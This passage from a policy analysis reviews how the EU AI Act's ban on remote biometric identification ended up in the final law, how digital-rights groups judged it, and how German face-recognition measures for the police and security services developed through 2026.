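
| Objection | Parliament's text, June 2023 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Only real-time use banned | Recordings covered too, with an exception for the police | Recordings not covered by the ban, but subject to conditions |
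| Only law enforcement covered | Everyone covered | Only law enforcement covered |
| Too many exceptions | None for live searches | Three purposes, each with conditions |
| National security left out | Only military systems left out | Left out if it is the system's only purpose |

The EU's general data protection rules narrow the gap for private companies. Article 5 expressly leaves these rules in place, and they already prohibit most processing of biometric data without explicit consent or another specific justification. A supermarket that scans every customer's face would probably break them. The campaign failed to get a simple ban that would apply regardless of consent.

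The final law is stricter about exceptions than the draft in most respects, and somewhat stricter than the Council's version, which the letter objected to. But the Council got some of what it wanted on identity checks. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble still lets officers use databases without prior authorisation under the Act to identify someone who refuses to give their name during a check.

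### The verdicts

Searches found no statement by Digitalcourage on the final text from December 2023 to mid-2024. Its umbrella organisation, EDRi, and the Reclaim Your Face coalition were both disappointed. EDRi's Sarah Chander said the day after the deal that the Act would be "mostly a shell of the AI law Europe really needs". Reclaim Your Face concluded in January 2024 that the Act would leave the vast majority of dangerous practices legal. By May, EDRi's *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* (2024) described the bans as "full of holes".

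Their most serious charge is that the Act legalises live face recognition for the first time in the EU. Taken literally, this is misleading, because the Act gives the police no power to use the technology, and a country that wants it must still pass its own law. Countries could already try to pass such a law before 2025, subject to data protection rules and fundamental rights, and the Act now restricts what it may contain. The charge is stronger as a political argument, because a minister who wants live identification can now copy three purposes and a list of offences from the Act and present the result as the European standard. EDRi had warned from the start that the Act could become such a blueprint.

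Defenders reply that the exceptions are narrow and supervised. The European Parliament's press release on the March vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists the limits on police use among the law's main achievements. *Keine Überwachung durch KI*, a paper by the Austrian digital rights group epicenter.works, opposes AI surveillance but also calls the exceptions "eng gefasst" (narrowly drawn).

The exceptions limit whom the police may look for, but not how many passers-by the software measures. Someone who considers that measurement harmless will find the safeguards for live searches fairly good, but no list of conditions could have satisfied the coalition, which considers it harmful. The defenders' case is weak on either view for searches of recordings, because the most useful kind needs no approval and the other conditions may not apply to some existing systems until 2030.

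The campaigners did list some gains. EDRi most valued the principle that democracies must ban some uses of AI, which industry and conservative politicians had opposed. According to the joint analysis, civil society persuaded lawmakers to require fundamental rights impact assessments and to make public authorities register the high-risk systems they use, though the campaigners doubted that the assessments would prevent abuses. EDRi also saw an opportunity in member states' freedom to adopt stricter rules, and followed up with *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024), a guide for activists.

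### The open letter of 13 March 2024

German groups tried to use that opening on the day the Parliament adopted the Act. Writing for AlgorithmWatch, Vieth-Ditlmann and Aszódi argued in *EU Parliament votes on AI Act* (2024) that member states would now have to close the surveillance loopholes. The same day, 17 organisations asked the members of the Bundestag to ban all remote biometric identification in Germany, live or retrospective. In their letter, AlgorithmWatch's *Offener Brief* (2024), they argued that the governing parties should pass a national ban because they could not fully achieve the European one they had promised. They added that in the "current political climate", democratic parties should leave as little as possible for a future government to abuse.

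Article 5 and Article 26(10) of the Act both allow stricter national laws on the use of these systems. In a statement to the Bundestag, the Commission asked only that new national rules concern how people use AI and add no requirements for the products themselves, because such requirements would interfere with the single market.

The Bundestag could meet the request to prevent live identification by doing nothing, as Meyer-Seitz had pointed out in 2022, but to stop searches of recordings as well, it would have had to pass a new ban on a method that investigators already used.

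The Chaos Computer Club and Digitale Gesellschaft, which had led the German campaign with Digitalcourage, signed the letter. Digitalcourage is not among the signatories.

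## What Germany has done since the AI Act was adopted

The campaigners had predicted that governments would use the exceptions in Article 5 as a blueprint for live face recognition, while defenders of the AI Act expected its conditions to keep police use narrow. Much of what Germany has done since 2024 is not evidence for either prediction, because the exceptions cover only real-time identification by the police. Searches of recordings, comparisons with pictures from the internet and software that detects suspicious movements are based on other laws, and a complete EU ban on live identification would not have affected them.

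### The 2024 hearing and the security package

In June 2024 the Bundestag held a hearing on a bill to amend the Federal Data Protection Act. heise online's *Data protection amendment* reports that much of the hearing concerned a ban on biometric surveillance in public spaces, which the bill did not contain. Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club called for a ban, as did Simone Ruf of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a group that litigates for civil rights. Eike Richter, a constitutional lawyer at Hamburg's police academy, had no constitutional objection and thought the constitution might even require one. He explained that German police may not identify people remotely without a law that permits it, but he considered this rule ineffective in practice. Marx gave the example of PerIS, a covert surveillance system that police in Saxony had commissioned and that became widely known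 only after a parliamentary inquiry.

The governing parties at first agreed not to use the loopholes in the AI Act. By September, after an Islamist attack on a festival in Solingen, they had proposed a security package that would let the police search the internet for a face. According to Digitale Gesellschaft's *Haltung zeigen*, a joint letter from 21 organisations, the BKA and the federal police could compare pictures and voices of suspects and wanted people with the whole public internet. The migration office could do the same to establish someone's identity, without any suspicion of a crime. The proposal broke the 2021 coalition agreement more plainly than the German comments in Brussels had, because the agreement promised anonymity on the internet as well as in public spaces.

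The Bundestag approved the searches on 18 October 2024 (Bundestag, *Gesetz zur Verbesserung der Terrorismusbekämpfung*, 2024). They never took effect because this part of the package failed in the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments. After the coalition broke up, the SPD and Greens introduced another bill on digital police powers in January 2025. A year later, the police could still compare faces only with their own databases.

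### Live identification in Frankfurt

Germany's first regular use of live face recognition began around Frankfurt's main station in summer 2025. *Für öffentliche Räume ohne automatisierte biometrische Erkennungssysteme* (Vogtschmidt, Bünger and colleagues, 2026), a Left party motion, calls it the breaking of a dam. Frankfurt's police are searching for people who did not volunteer, unlike in the earlier trial at Südkreuz.

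The ban in Article 5 already applied by then, so the police need a Hesse state law that stays within its three exceptions. Vogtschmidt and colleagues do not name the provision. The Frankfurt deployment is directly relevant to the campaigners' prediction, because the European Parliament's text of June 2023 would have made it illegal.

The AI Act allows stricter national laws, and the motion asked the government to use this option to ban remote identification altogether. The government's own bill to implement the Act contained no such restrictions.

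### Searching the internet for a face

The Christian Democrats (CDU and CSU) and the SPD have governed since May 2025. Their coalition agreement provides for internet face searches, although the SPD had previously promised to rule out biometric recognition in public. The interior ministry drafted the first bills in June 2025, and three bills had reached the Bundestag by summer 2026.

Under the 2026 drafts, investigators could search for suspects and witnesses, the BKA and federal police could also search to avert dangers, and the migration office could check foreigners without a valid passport, according to AlgorithmWatch's comments, *Stellungnahme zum „Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit“* (Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026). The government argues in the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit*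 (Bundestag, 2026) that the police must be able to respond to new threats, above all from Islamic State. The practical attraction is that a suspect who is missing from the police database because the police have never photographed them may well appear in a friend's holiday pictures.

The main legal objection is that such a search needs a face database, and Article 5(1)(e) forbids AI systems that build one through untargeted scraping. Lewandowski, of Hamburg's University of Applied Sciences, made the technical case that a database is needed in a report for AlgorithmWatch in September 2025. Software can compare two pictures without a database, but to find one face among billions, it must already have collected the pictures, turned them into templates and indexed them. Otherwise it has to go through the web again for every search. If it could download and measure 100 pictures a second, searching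 two billion pictures on a single platform would take about 230 days for each suspect.

The Bundestag's research service asked three more experts, who agreed with Lewandowski on the technology. But its analysis, the Bundestag's *Biometrischer Abgleich mit Bildern aus dem Internet* (2026), finds the legal conclusion too sweeping, because the ban applies only if three conditions are met:

1. Someone creates or expands a face recognition database. The planned searches would probably meet this condition. The European Commission's guidelines count even a temporary database.
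2. The scraping is untargeted. Collecting every face online would be, but building a new database for each case, limited to a particular group of people, would not.
3. An AI system does the work. An ordinary program can download pictures from websites without AI, and older algorithms can also measure faces without it.

The second condition still allows limited searches. If detectives know that a suspect belongs to a certain sports club, they can collect a few hundred pictures from the club's pages and compare them. This is slow and works only when the police already know something about the suspect, but the research service points out that investigators with no other leads may accept these limits.

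Building the database without AI looks like a weaker way to avoid the ban. The research service says that a mere collection of photographs is not a face recognition database, so turning them into templates is part of building one. Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann argue that this step inevitably requires AI. That may be too strong, but the BKA switched its own face recognition to AI in September 2024, reportedly cutting the error rate to below one percent. To stay outside the ban, the police would have to go back to the older kind of software for a much harder task. The ban does not cover voices, because Article 5(1)(e) protects only facial images.

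The government's drafts address the objection indirectly, by referring to an "automated application" without specifying AI and by requiring the police to delete the collected data immediately after a search unless it provides a lead. Deletion alone doesn't solve the problem, given the Commission's view of temporary databases. If the police cannot do the search themselves, the drafts also let them send a picture to public bodies or private companies, including some outside the EU. Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann suspect that officials added this clause because they know that searching without a database would not work.

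The police could use a company such as Clearview AI, which already has the database, instead of building their own. But data protection authorities in the Netherlands, France, Greece and Italy have fined Clearview a total of €90.5 million, and AlgorithmWatch argues that a state bound by the rule of law may not buy an illegal service. This is the strongest version of the objection because it does not depend on how the police design their own software. The EU's Court of Justice has not yet ruled on any of these questions.

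The bills had their first reading on 8 July 2026. Experts' views at a hearing on 21 September ranged from approval to complete rejection, according to the Bundestag's *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse* (2026). A month later, the searches were still only planned. The Bundesrat may not be able to stop them this time, because the government has put the parts that need the Bundesrat's consent in a separate bill on international terrorism.

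### AI cameras at railway stations

Legislation on live identification moved faster. On 10 July 2026 a majority of the Bundestag members present approved a reform of the Federal Police Act. taz's *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (2026) reports that the reform allows real-time face recognition at stations and other places under the federal police's control. The vote did not count because the law needed a majority of all members. MPs repeated the vote on 25 September, when 322 voted in favour, six more than necessary. The Bundesrat also approved the law. Pforzheimer Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026) gives no date for its entry into force.

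The police may use live recognition only in "special danger situations". Supporters gave the example of an abducted child, which is also the most favourable case technically because the system searches for only one person. In the second phase of the Südkreuz trial, a list of about 300 people produced some 87 false alarms a day. If false alarms rise in proportion to the length of the list, a search for one child would produce about one false alarm every three days.

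The interior ministry defended the power in a speech to the Bundestag, calling stations and airports axes of freedom that need protection (Bundesregierung, *Bulletin Nr. 72-2*, 2026). DW's *Germany massively expands federal police powers* (2026) reports that experts expect challenges in the constitutional court.

The same law lets the federal police use software that detects movements such as swinging a fist, drawing a knife or falling onto the tracks. The software does not identify anyone, so the ban on remote identification does not apply. Schwarzbeck warns in *Einer Demokratie unwürdig* (2026) that movement detection and remote identification will arrive at stations together and could become a single system that detects unwanted behaviour and identifies the person. Under the new law, a raised fist would not be enough to start a face search, though a later majority could change that.

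### More searches of police photographs

Retrospective identification has grown most clearly, and the police needed no new law for it. The BKA has run its face recognition system since 2008. Federal and state criminal police offices made about 313,500 searches with it in 2025, up from 121,000 the year before, according to *Kritik an Gesichtserkennung bei Demo-Teilnehmenden* (Rochel, 2026). The database now covers 5.4 million people.

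Rochel also describes testimony from a trial over a break-in at the Ulm site of the Israeli arms company Elbit Systems. An investigator testified that he had run pictures of a registered demonstration through face recognition to see whether the defendants had come to police attention before. He also identified four other demonstrators who have no connection to the case, and their names, dates of birth and addresses went into the file. He cited a "principle of completeness". David Werdermann, a lawyer at GFF, considers this illegal without concrete signs that the four were accomplices. The state police declined to discuss an ongoing trial but said that the relevant laws govern their collection of data.

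Digitalcourage and its allies feared a search much like this one when they objected to leaving recordings out of the ban. The AI Act's conditions for such searches do not apply until December 2027, so for now the four demonstrators have to rely on German law and data protection rules.

### Have the exceptions led to more surveillance?

At the end of 2026 the main measures stood as follows:

| Measure | Type | Who may be searched for | Legal basis | Status |
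|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras in Frankfurt | Real-time identification | At most, the groups in Article 5 | State law, within Article 5 | In use |
| Face recognition at stations | Real-time identification | People sought in special danger situations | Federal Police Act, within Article 5 | Passed |
| Movement detection at stations | Behaviour detection | Nobody | Federal Police Act | Passed |
| Cameras in Mannheim and Hamburg | Behaviour detection | Nobody | State police powers | In use |
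| BKA database searches | Retrospective identification | Unknown people in police images | Existing German law | In use |
| Internet face searches | Matching against internet images | Suspects, witnesses, people linked to dangers, foreigners without passports | Three federal bills | Not passed |

Only Frankfurt and the face recognition at stations depend on the exceptions. Both fit the campaigners' prediction, and there is some evidence that politicians treat Article 5 as a template. Committees of the Bundesrat (2026) recommended asking for a live identification power for the BKA too, and cited the exception for threats by its number.

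It is harder to show that the exceptions caused the new laws. The interior ministry wanted live recognition at stations before the Commission published its draft, and the attacks of 2024 and 2025 gave politicians a reason to expand police powers with or without the AI Act. Without any EU rules, Germany might have passed a broader law. The exceptions clearly left the decision to national majorities, and the majority in Germany changed.

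Defenders can point out that the federal law, as reported, covers dangers but not the search for ordinary suspects, although Article 5 would also allow such searches for serious offences. This is a real limit in the law as written, but the experience from one district in Frankfurt is too little to show whether it will hold in practice.

The intelligence services are a separate risk, because the AI Act does not cover systems used only for national security. A government draft from July 2026 would have let them search the internet for faces and given the domestic service access to surveillance cameras. The Bundestag passed an amended version on 13 November (Bundestag, *Namentliche Abstimmungen*, 2026), but it is unclear whether that version includes those powers.

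### Digitalcourage after the AI Act

Digitalcourage is much less visible in these disputes than it was in 2023. It did not sign the joint letter of September 2024 or the Chaos Computer Club's *Alle werden überwacht* (2025), in which 20 organisations asked the new government to withdraw its plans for internet searches. The Chaos Computer Club and Digitale Gesellschaft signed both. This is weak evidence that Digitalcourage was inactive, and Aktion Freiheit statt Angst's *Weg in den Überwachungsstaat* (2026) lists it among the groups that strongly criticised the government's package in spring 2026. The article does not quote Digitalcourage, so its particular objections remain unclear.

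AlgorithmWatch now runs the most visible campaign. Its petition against the bills gathered more than 167,000 signatures between mid-April and 8 July 2026 (Baack, 2026, *Mehr als 167.000 Unterschriften gegen das Überwachungspaket*). That is over five times as many as Reclaim Your Face collected in Germany in almost a year and a half, although AlgorithmWatch did not have to follow the EU's rules on signatories' personal data.
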